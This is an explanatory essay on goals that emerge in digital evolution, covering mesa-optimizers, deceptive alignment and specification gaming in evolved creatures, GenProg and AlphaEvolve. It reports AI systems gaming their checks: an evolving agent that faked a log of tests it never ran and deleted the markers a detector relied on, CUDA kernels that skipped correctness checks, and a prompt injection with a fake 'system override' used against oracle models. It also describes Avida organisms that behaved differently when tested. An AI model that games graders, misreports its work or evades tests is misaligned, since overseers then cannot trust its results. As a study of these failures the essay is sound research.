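# What digital evolution experiments reveal about goals that emerge without being specified

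## How digital evolution works, and three things "goal" can mean

Digital evolution is evolution that runs inside a computer. Programs, simulated creatures or neural networks multiply with small random changes. Some leave more copies than others, and over many rounds their descendants take over the population. Engineers use the method to search for designs, such as a stable gait for a legged robot. Biologists use it to study evolution more easily than they can in living organisms.

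Digital evolution rests on the idea that evolution needs no particular material. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. The paper presents 32 anecdotes from over 50 researchers, most of whom got results they didn't expect. It is easy to describe such results in terms of goals. For example, a simulated creature that gathers at a food source seems to want food. Judging whether it wants anything requires some knowledge of how the experiments run.

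### The evolutionary loop

Every digital organism has a genome, a data structure such as a list of numbers or instructions that determines how the organism behaves. Suppose the genome is a list of six moves, each either L (one square left) or R (one square right), and the experimenter wants organisms that travel to the right. The experimenter writes a fitness function, an explicit score that the program uses to choose which organisms to copy. Here the score is the number of squares an organism ends up to the right of its starting point. The program generates four random genomes and runs them.

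| Creature | Genome | Score | Copies in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R L R R L R | +2 | 2 |
| B | L L R L R L | −2 | 0 |
| C | R R L R R R | +4 | 2 |
| D | L R L R R L | 0 | 0 |

Running the creatures and scoring them is the evaluation step. In the selection step, the program keeps the best two, A and C, and discards the others. It then copies each survivor twice, and each letter has a small chance of flipping during copying, which supplies the variation. Suppose one copy of C comes out unchanged (+4) and the other flips its third letter (+6), while one copy of A flips its second letter (+4) and the other its last (0). The average score has risen from 1 to 3.5 in one generation, even though one of the three mutations was harmful. The program flips letters without regard to their effect, and all the improvement comes from selecting which creatures to keep.

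The best genome is now R R R R R R. It contains six moves and no reference to distance, and the score exists only in the experimenter's code.

Goldstein and Soyer (2008), in *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*, ran the same loop on a larger scale. They placed 1,000 simulated bacteria on a square 100 units wide, with a stimulus that represented favourable conditions and peaked at the centre. Each genome set the strengths of the interactions among a few proteins connecting a receptor to a motor, and all the strengths began at zero. Each bacterium started from the same off-centre point and moved for 5,000 time steps. At each step it either swam straight on or "tumbled", turning to face a random new direction. The program then drew five bacteria at random and copied the one that had absorbed the most stimulus, repeating this until it had 1,000 copies for the next generation. Each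 copy had a one-in-ten chance of a small change to one interaction strength. The average amount of stimulus absorbed rose within a few generations and then levelled off, and the bacteria came to gather at the centre instead of wandering over the whole square.

### Selection with and without a written score

In both examples, the experimenter acts like a horse breeder who decides which animals to mate. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with a mode closer to natural selection, in which the experimenter writes no fitness function. Digital organisms compete for scarce resources, such as the processor time they need to run their copying instructions or the memory they need to write their offspring.

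In a simple example, a computer's memory has room for four programs that copy themselves, and the computer erases the oldest whenever space runs out. One program needs ten steps to make a copy and the other three need twenty. The faster program makes two copies in the time each of the others makes one, so its descendants soon tend to fill the memory, even though no line of code ranks the programs. The programs differ in fitness, which is an individual's actual success at leaving copies. A fitness function is a score the experimenter uses to try to control that success. Without one, the experimenter has to find out afterwards why some programs left more copies than others.

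*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recasts Atari video games and robot tasks as matters of life and death, with no reward. It describes evolution as a property of organisms that reproduce under pressure to survive, which only looks like an algorithm applied to them. That description is fair, but the programmer still makes design choices that affect what evolves. In the toy memory, the programmer chose the rule "erase the oldest", and "erase the longest" would have favoured different programs. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) reports the argument that some aspects of reproduction always need to be designed in advance, and adds that self-reproduction alone does not ensure that organisms can evolve new ways of interacting.

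### Three meanings, tried on three systems

An evolved creature's "goal" can mean three things. The *selection criterion* is whatever determines which creatures leave copies. It belongs to the outer process, so it can apply to creatures with nothing going on inside them. An *apparent goal* is a regularity in behaviour that an observer can describe as aiming at something. An *internal goal* is an evaluation inside the agent that treats some outcomes as better than others and steers its choices or its learning accordingly. For the creature R R R R R R, the selection criterion is distance to the right, the apparent goal is going right, and there is no internal goal.

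A thermostat is harder to place. Its designers chose it because it keeps rooms at a set temperature, so that is its selection criterion in a loose sense. Whether it has an apparent goal is less clear. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) follows Dennett in treating the thermostat as the borderline case, since "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of the same behaviour. To make this comparison a calculation, an observer works out how probable the behaviour would be on average across a set of candidate goals (*G*) and across a set of candidate input-output rules (*D*). If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is *G* / (*G* + *D*). The result depends only on the behaviour and the observer's candidates, so it can be high for a system that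 merely reacts. One example in the paper is the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Even with the program's search procedure switched off, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than its list of weights.

An ordinary thermostat stores a target temperature and compares a temperature reading with it, which is about the least that could count as an internal goal. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that similar feedback systems need not store a target. Plants achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target.

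Goldstein and Soyer's simulated bacteria have a clear selection criterion (stimulus absorbed) and a clear apparent goal (reaching the source). They evolved a very simple pathway that needs only two proteins. When there is little stimulus, the protein that can reverse the motor stays mostly inactive and the bacterium swims straight. When there is a lot, the protein switches on and stays on, so the bacterium tumbles roughly in place. Bacteria accumulate where the stimulus is strong because they barely move once they get there. The gut bacterium *E. coli* typically uses a more elaborate mechanism that compares the present concentration with the recent past and reduces tumbling when conditions are improving. When Goldstein and Soyer started five runs with pathways of that kind, the simpler mechanism replaced them every time, although they caution that their simulated conditions do not show it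 to be better in general. A signal that modulates tumbling hardly counts as an evaluation, and saying that the bacterium wants food adds little to a description of the pathway.

A chess program is different in kind because its scoring rule is a separate part. The program generates many possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. Reversing the scoring rule alone would make the same search steer towards defeat.

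### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave AI safety researchers a vocabulary for cases where an outer process produces something like the chess program that nobody designed. In it, a system counts as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Because the definition depends on internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, while the person who searched for a good cap was one.

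The *base optimizer* is the outer process, such as training or evolution, that searches over agents, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select them. If the selected agent is itself an optimizer, it is called a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. The paper also defines a *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so identifying this objective explains little about systems that do not optimize.

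Since no one writes the mesa-objective, it can differ from the base objective and still produce good results for as long as conditions stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. Put the agent among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and the two come apart. (A mismatch could also persist because the agent models its training and behaves well in order to get through it, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.)

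Their motivating case is biological evolution, which to a first approximation selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an organism and its relatives pass on their shared genes. Plants only carry out heuristics that selection produced. Human brains also plan, and for things other than the frequency of their genes, so a person may decide to have no children. On this reading, evolution is the base optimizer and brains are mesa-optimizers with objectives of their own. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

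Part of that scrutiny concerns whether evolution has an objective at all. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) distinguish a bacterium's replication from the things it regulates during its life, such as its temperature, its acidity and its movement towards chemicals. They argue that replication is a threshold to pass, not a quantity to maximize, and that organisms in different niches cannot be ranked on a common scale. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha holds that one can apply without the other, because selection yields adaptations only under assumptions that often fail. These objections are strongest where organisms simply survive and copy themselves, since an experimenter who writes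 a fitness function specifies the base objective in the code.

Another objection is that the definition of an optimizer is too narrow. *Selection vs Control* points out that the definition excludes plants and probably guided missiles, which can hit their targets by following a formula, without searching among plans. Such a system could still do serious damage by pursuing the wrong thing. The objection matters for evolved creatures with an *inherited reward function*, a genetically transmitted rule that an individual uses during its life to judge which outcomes are good. Such a creature may never look ahead, but it still has an internal goal. It may even qualify as a mesa-optimizer, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters.

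### What an experiment has to show

An experimenter finds out what the selection criterion is by reading the code that does the selecting or, where there is no score, by measuring which individuals leave copies. The finished agent's behaviour is weak evidence of the criterion, which is itself weak evidence of how the agent works internally.

Behaviour alone is usually consistent with several goals at once. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what it would take to show that a mouse in a maze has the goal of eating cheese. The mouse might want any food, only this piece of cheese, or something yellow. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other for a mouse that wants some. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. A more modest conclusion is that experimenters have to create conditions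 in which the rival descriptions predict different behaviour.

Biologists have done this with real bacteria. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolize and ignores others that it metabolizes extensively. "It approaches whatever excites certain receptors" therefore fits its behavior better than "it seeks nourishment". *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) contrasts this with the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, which does not approach chemicals that resemble its attractants but that it cannot metabolize. If researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops approaching that one but still approaches the others. Later work found that the behavior of *E. coli* also depends partly on metabolism. In ordinary surroundings an observer could describe both species as looking for food.

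*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses between two squares. The mouse reaches the square it intended with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these two results swap. A mouse that learns of the change and switches sides counts as an agent. A thermostat does not, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an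 agent when taken together.

The same distinction applies to digital evolution. If R suddenly moved creatures to the left, R R R R R R would move in the wrong direction, while a fresh run of the loop would produce L L L L L L. Kenton and colleagues infer that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Rerunning evolution under new conditions therefore tests the loop, while testing an individual requires moving it into those conditions without further selection.

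Sometimes the condition to change is what the agent believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run without safety training. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards will act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained copies of the model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when trained to believe the reverse. For an earlier version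 the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader drove the later model's choices. The researchers say their measure does not distinguish between a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself and one that seeks it as a means to something else.

To test for an internal goal, researchers have to look inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined all three kinds of evidence on one language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid. The model did well, but when they added a key that opened nothing, it picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They then trained small classifiers to decode the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were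 wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many moves that seemed to stray from the goal look more like errors about location. However, when the team altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They therefore leave the causal link between these representations and the behaviour as an open problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that inspection can work in general, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and an agent's goal may depend partly on its surroundings. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the weights could not identify the task better than chance. This result is a reason not to look for a universal signature of goals, but it counts for less when an experimenter can trace how a particular agent works, as Goldstein and Soyer did with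 their two-protein pathways. The decisive experiment is then to change the suspected evaluator, leave the senses and the means of movement as they were, and see whether the creature starts to pursue something else.

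## High scores without the intended behaviour

In many of the best-known results of digital evolution, the creature scored well through an *exploit*, meaning that it satisfied the fitness function as written but didn't do what the experimenter wanted. These creatures have no internal evaluator that could change. Researchers used to treat exploits as bugs to fix or amusing stories for talks, and published few of them.

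Lehman and colleagues collected such stories to put them on record. They sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits". They released the collection in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2020. The people behind each selected submission became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. The anecdotes fall roughly into four categories. *Misspecified fitness functions* rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. *Unintended debugging* covers creatures that exploited faults in software or hardware, such as errors in simulated physics. The other two categories are solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and solutions that resembled those in nature.

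The collection includes exploits from many laboratories and many kinds of program, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur. Researchers whose experiments went as planned had no story to send in, and the organizers kept only the best of what they received. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what they meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". That judgement is based on experience, but it concerns only the experiments that produced surprises and doesn't establish how many do.

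Anecdotes can't establish a rate, because that requires a list of every case checked. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks that test AI agents at a computer's command line. Leading models that saw only the task description could cheat the automatic grading on 323 of them, or 16%. This is the share of tasks on which the models could cheat, not the share of attempts in which they did.

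### Falling, flipping and sorting nothing

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. Small neural networks turned signals from the limbs into twisting forces at the joints, and body and network evolved together. To get creatures that travelled over land, Sims used average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds as the fitness function. He hoped for clever limbs or snakelike motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

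If a rigid tower ten metres tall topples about its base, its midpoint travels five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores about twice as much. The fitness function did not penalise height, and a stiff tower needs no coordination between joints, so random mutation can produce one far more easily than a working gait. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that it had already used up the energy stored in its starting posture.

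Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first measured fitness as the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally also tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then switched to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower scored zero. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, however, and seemed to jump nearly ten times better. Krcah saw what they were doing only when he watched them. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air.

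The table below applies the two measures, and a third, to three imaginary bodies. The jumper has roughly the same dimensions as Krcah's, and the other figures are invented.

| Body | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Greatest height of whichever block is lowest at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, clears the ground by 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
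| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Heavy head on an 80 cm pole, flips over | 70 cm | 70 cm | about 0 cm |

The measure in the last column is closest to what people mean by jumping, and it is the only one that ranks the jumper first. It is also much easier to think of after hearing about the flip. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias and ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. Even the better measure would still give a high score to a creature that got into the air through a fault in the simulated physics.

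The third case is GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them. Its fitness function is the number of user-written tests a program passes. When MIT Lincoln Lab tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

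In other experiments with GenProg, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare against. In another project, the researchers limited each program's processor time to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

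Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all of these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain operations. For the sorting program, an obvious change is to also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

### A fault in the score

Calling these results cheating, as people often do, can be misleading because it suggests that the evolved program was trying to get a high score. Once one program had deleted the files, other programs also received perfect scores, though nothing in their own code had contributed. Even the program that deleted the files came from random edits, and need not have contained anything that referred to tests or scores.

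The same is true of the other cases. The network in one of Sims's creatures turned limb signals into forces, while the simulator computed the score, an average, outside the network. Most of the creature's success came from its body shape. The repaired sorting program returned an empty list whether or not it was being tested. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the base objective was wrong, and the evolved agents scored well on it. They showed no sign of a mesa-objective that could have differed from it.

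One of the tall creatures, if placed unchanged in Sims's corrected simulation, would fall over during the settling period and then score almost nothing. Similarly, R R R R R R would go the wrong way if R moved creatures to the left.

In the imaginary maze where every door is red, the agent may end up pursuing red objects even though the experimenter rewards the right thing. Improving the score would not reveal this while all the doors are red. By contrast, Sims and the GenProg researchers removed their exploits by changing the scoring or forbidding certain operations. Krcah's second measure opened another loophole, but that loophole was also in the score. These cases are therefore good evidence that people find it hard to write down what they want, but they give little support to the idea that evolved agents acquire aims of their own.

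Systems can score highly without the intended behaviour partly because experts leave out requirements that seem to them too obvious to mention. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal specification and outperformed two earlier designs by a factor of two, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick.

One reasonable objection to this division is that a mistake in the base objective can determine what a mesa-objective is about. Suppose Sims's creatures had been able to learn during their lives, guided by an inherited reward function. Under the uncorrected score, selection would have favoured creatures that found falling rewarding. If Sims had then corrected the score and stopped the evolution, those creatures would still have had falling as an internal goal and would have kept looking for things to fall off.

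The two kinds of failure can occur together. The anecdotes do not rule this out, but they do not show it either, because these creatures and programs had no inner reward around which a goal could form. A loophole can even remove the need for learning. Some networks in the collection exploited the fact that food and poison alternated instead of learning which food was poisonous.

### When a language model writes the variants

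GenProg's edits were blind. In several recent systems, a language model is instead given some of the better programs so far and writes each new variant. One of these systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps a population of programs and scores each new one with code that the user normally supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The evolving programs were usually search procedures. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and its score was the quality of that object.

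Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 problems and equalled it on 36. Google DeepMind (2026) has since credited the system with helping to solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions.

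Terence Tao gives an example in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. Tao's team used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every corner has four others equidistant from it. Their first evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners almost on top of one another. If two corners are a billionth of a unit apart, their distances from any third point differ by at most a billionth, so the evaluator counted those distances as equal.

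The scoring rule in the published paper closes this loophole. It scales every polygon to the same width and divides the error at each corner by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Shrinking that side to a thousandth of the width multiplies the error by a million. With this rule, AlphaEvolve produced polygons in which every corner was equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none in which every corner was equidistant from four.

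Tao writes that designing an evaluator that resists such exploits takes non-trivial human effort. For the "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits round a corner in a corridor, the team counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Otherwise the shape might have passed through a wall between the moments the computer checked. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the mathematician's remaining tasks.

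Exploits can also get into published results. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. The company claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the check for correct output. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces the statement in which Sakana AI acknowledged this and apologized.

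A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how much exploits can inflate a result. The team ran its system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for such work, and the average speedup was 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with known loopholes, it fell to 1.49 times, less than a quarter of the apparent gain. This is only a rough measure of the exploits' share, since leaving out a task also leaves out any real improvement on it. Individual kernels showed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team's replacement benchmark runs each kernel from varied starting states and on several kinds of input, and the search still found kernels up to 2.5 times faster than the standard ones.

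The exploits described so far are much like GenProg's, but a more novel kind appeared when Georgiev and colleagues let the evolving programs question other language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct answer earned 1,000 units, and for 10 units the program could question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. The programs evolved questions that sometimes led the oracle to reveal the formula, for instance by restating it while discussing whether the function was periodic. The best programs then differed mainly in how fast they got the oracle to reveal it. The team stopped the leak by restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no", but its answers were often wrong because it was a weak model.

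In another game, three guards stood in front of doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one was truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed the rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards made mistakes on questions about how they would answer other questions.

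Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Then the language model writing the variants proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" by prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that overrides its instructions. The final version of the question contained a notice of a system override and an instruction for the guard to answer truthfully whatever its role, and it earned the full $110.

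In this case, the language model writing the variants did represent the weakness in the evaluator, and described it in words before exploiting it. The program that evolved was still just a pair of questions and a rule for choosing a door. The researchers had given the system the goal of winning more money, but had not specified how to do it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of that name in which the evolving program is harder to separate from the author of its variants. The population consists of coding agents, each made of a language model and the code that surrounds it, and each new agent comes from an existing one that has rewritten its own code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one agent wrote a fake log of software tests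 it had never run, and later took the log as proof that its changes worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that don't pretend to use tools. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the record. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. Agents could score up to 2 on each of three tasks. After 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as removing invented tool results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers caught this because the system keeps a history of every change.

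It is unclear whether the agent was trying to defeat the detector. The researchers had hidden the checking code from it, and a comment in the rewritten code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. A careless rewrite that happened to disable the detector would have received the same perfect score. But Zhang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code, which suggests that the language models sometimes used what they knew about the test. Evolution did not give the models that tendency, because their weights stayed fixed throughout and selection acted only on the code around them.

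## Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Selection can produce organisms that evade a test even when the variants come only from random mutation. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, saw this when his digital organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever he measured their replication rate.

### Playing dead

The organisms ran in Avida, a program for evolution experiments that Ofria and two colleagues began developing in 1993. In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke describe each organism as a self-contained virtual computer. Its genome is a list of instructions, normally drawn from a set of 26, which the organism runs one after another. To reproduce, the organism has to copy its genome into fresh memory and split off the copy. Avida puts the offspring into the population, usually in place of another organism. Mutations occasionally swap one instruction for another.

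An organism can also read numbers from an input buffer and write results to an output buffer. If it writes the correct result of certain logical operations, Avida gives it more processor time, so it runs its whole genome faster, including the instructions that copy it. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) reports that, in the standard set-up, the easiest operations double an organism's speed. The hardest, which checks two numbers digit by digit for matches, multiplies it by 32.

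Ofria was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. They can replicate faster or have genomes that mutations are less likely to damage. He wanted to study resistance to damage on its own, so he tried to stop replication from getting faster. After each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

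Because every improvement was deleted as soon as it appeared, replication rates should have stayed level. Lehman and colleagues report that they did at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realized that he was using the same input numbers in every test, whereas the numbers in the population varied at random. The organisms had evolved to halt when they received the test's numbers, so they passed by appearing not to replicate at all. In the population, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

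Ofria gave Discover magazine (2005) a slightly different account, in which the organisms "stopped processing numbers" during the test. In that case, they may have lost only the bonus for logical operations and kept copying themselves at the basic speed. Either response would pass a test that removed only the faster mutants. Neither account includes the evolved code or the number of runs, so the exact mechanism is uncertain, but it could have been simple. Avida's instructions include arithmetic, comparisons and jumps, which a genome could use to skip its copying routine when an input had a certain value.

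Such a trait could spread if a mutation made an organism halt when given the test's numbers. The mutant would pass because it would be slower in the test than its parent, and the mutation would barely harm it in the population, where those numbers rarely appear. The test would then measure a speed of zero for its descendants, whatever else their genomes contained, so any later mutation that made them faster in the population would also pass.

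Mutants that hid their advantage from Ofria's test benefited because the test deleted those that would have done best in the population. Covert later used Avida's test processor, a copy of the organisms' virtual hardware, to remove harmful mutations instead. An organism that hid a harmful mutation from that test would only have kept the mutation and been harmed by it.

### Performing the task half the time

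Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs in the population, so that no particular numbers distinguished the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded operations only some of the time. One that performed an operation half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it ran faster afterwards. Random inputs make this easy. For example, a program that performs the operation only when the first number is even will do so about half the time.

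A calculation shows why this works. Suppose an operation makes an organism four times as fast, and a mutant performs it with probability *p* while its parent never does. The mutant passes the test with probability 1 − *p*. If it passes, its average speed in the population is 1 + 3*p* times its parent's, a gain of 3*p*. Its expected gain before the test is therefore 3*p*(1 − *p*).

| *p* | Chance of passing | Gain in speed if it passes | Expected gain | Expected speed, counting deletion as zero |
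|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The expected gain is zero for a mutant that never performs the operation, and also for one that always performs it, because the system deletes it. The gain is greatest at *p* = 1/2. The last column also includes the ordinary reproduction lost when the system deletes a mutant, which lowers the best value of *p* to 1/3. The best value would be about 0.48 with a 32-fold bonus, and zero with a bonus that only doubled the speed, because the gain would not justify the risk of deletion.

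The calculation leaves out later generations. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so descendants without new mutations inherited the extra speed without being tested. If the operation doubles an organism's speed, then after ten rounds of copying a mutant with *p* = 0.5 can expect about 29 times as many descendants as one with *p* = 0 (0.5 × 1.5¹⁰), and a mutant with *p* = 0.8 about 71 times as many (0.2 × 1.8¹⁰). A high mutation rate reduces this advantage because more of the descendants have to face the test again. The calculation also ignores competition for space and assumes that a single run decides the test. These details change the best value of *p*, but a mutant that always performs the operation fails the test in every version.

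The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and delete, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. When replication is measured throughout an organism's ordinary life, the organism can't escape deletion by slowing down only during a test. Comparing it with all its ancestors, not just its parent, also stops small gains from building up unnoticed.

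### Robots that misled their competitors

Avida's organisms hid their speed from the process that deleted them, and robots in experiments at two universities in Lausanne evolved to mislead one another. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated groups of ten small robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

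Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so attracting others could mean losing a place. Each robot had a simple neural network that connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, two for steering and one for the light. The genome set the strengths of the 30 connections.

The researchers varied whether the robots in a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 groups evolving for 500 generations. When the robots were identical and selection acted on groups, honest signals evolved. In 12 runs the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue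 light. Signalling at poison can therefore be a warning, but it worked less well than signalling at food, with an average score of 197 against 260.

When the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals, however, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, yet in 17 of those runs they still tended to approach blue light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. Lehman and colleagues write that such robots signalled at the poison once others had come to treat blue as a sign of food. The original paper says only that they signalled away from the food.

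In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) traced why robots kept approaching a misleading light, using only unrelated robots and individual selection. In one experiment, they made every robot flash at random, half the time. As the robots got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, making the area brighter. The light then became a useful clue to where the food was, although no robot was signalling, and after generation 9 the robots were reliably approaching it.

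In the main experiment, how the robots used the light could evolve. To measure how much the light revealed about the food's location, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are those frequencies, the uncertainty about the location is *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is at most ln 4. The information in the light is then *I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4. It is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if the light always shows which quarter the food is in.

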